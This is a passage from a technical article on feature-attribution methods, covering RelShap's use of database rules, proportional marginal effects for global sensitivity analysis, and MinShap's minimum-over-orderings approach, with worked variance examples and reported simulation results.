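The structure is more certain when a database's rules determine it. *RelShap* uses these rules to exclude impossible inputs. In its main example, age determines life stage, so an applicant aged 35 can't be "older". KernelSHAP attributed a loan decision mainly to life stage, with a value of 0.23. With the rule in place, life stage's value was 0 and age ranked first.

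A controlled test used a model that depended only on age for possible inputs but responded to life stage for impossible ones. KernelSHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of coalitions, ManifoldShap in 5.1%, an estimated conditional distribution in 4.8%, and RelShap in none. RelShap always gave age the larger value, while the other methods sometimes favoured life stage. The test shows that the rule works as intended when it is correct. On nine further datasets, the rankings often changed by more than random variation would explain, but there was no independent check of whether they improved.

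RelShap can also look for rules in the data itself, which is risky with small tables. If no two people in a table have the same age, age appears to determine every other column.

### Dividing in proportion

Some methods need no causal graph because they change how the contributions are combined. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a rule that gives an unused feature zero even when it is correlated with a used one. Let $w_i$ be the variance that remains unexplained when every feature except $i$ is known. With two features, the shares are

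$$\phi_i = \mathrm{Var}(f(X))\,\frac{w_i}{w_1+w_2}$$

For $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, $w_1$ is $4\times0.36=1.44$ and $w_2$ is 0, so $x_1$ gets all 4 units. For $2x_1+x_2$, $w_1$ is 1.44 and $w_2$ is 0.36, so the rule splits the total of 8.2 four to one, into 6.56 and 1.64. Shapley effects split it into 4.64 and 3.56. With more than two features, the rule takes a weighted average over orderings, where the weights depend on the variance left unexplained without each group of features.

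Calculating these shares requires the same model runs and knowledge of the conditional distributions as calculating Shapley effects. However, the rule does not satisfy linearity, and it gives no credit to a root cause, such as the season, that acts only through other features. The shares also jump when two features become exact copies. For $2x_1$, they are (4, 0) at a correlation of 0.9999. At a correlation of 1, knowing either feature is enough, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 0, and the extended formula that Herin and colleagues use for such cases gives (2, 2). Their definition of an unused feature excludes exact copies.

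In a simulated robot arm with four segment lengths and four strongly correlated angles, Shapley effects gave each angle between 6% and 10% of the variance. The proportional rule gave one angle 15% and the others between 5% and 8%. Herin and colleagues consider this clearer ranking an advantage, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Taking the minimum

Choosing which features to keep may not require dividing credit at all. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average of a feature's contributions over all orderings with the smallest of them. Suppose $x_1$ influences $x_2$, which influences $x_3$, which influences the outcome, and each step adds independent noise with variance 1. If the value of a coalition is the variance in the outcome that it explains, the contributions are as follows.

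| Ordering | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three features have positive Shapley values, but only $x_3$ improves the prediction in every ordering, and $x_3$ alone predicts as well as all three together.

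In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, Zheng and Raskutti sampled 50 orderings and retrained a model at each step. They compared MinShap with three other ways to select features, including one that drops each feature in turn and measures the loss of accuracy. MinShap was more accurate in all four settings. The sets it selected in different runs overlapped by 78% to 98% on average, compared with 67% to 74% for dropping features in turn. Repeating the dropping method on many subsamples closed most of the gap but took much longer.

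The minimum is informative only if a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. A model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1 violates this condition. Neither feature adds anything on its own, so both have a minimum of zero, although the output depends on both. Exact copies satisfy the condition, but each copy adds nothing once the other is known. Both therefore get zero, and dropping every feature with a zero loses the information the copies share.
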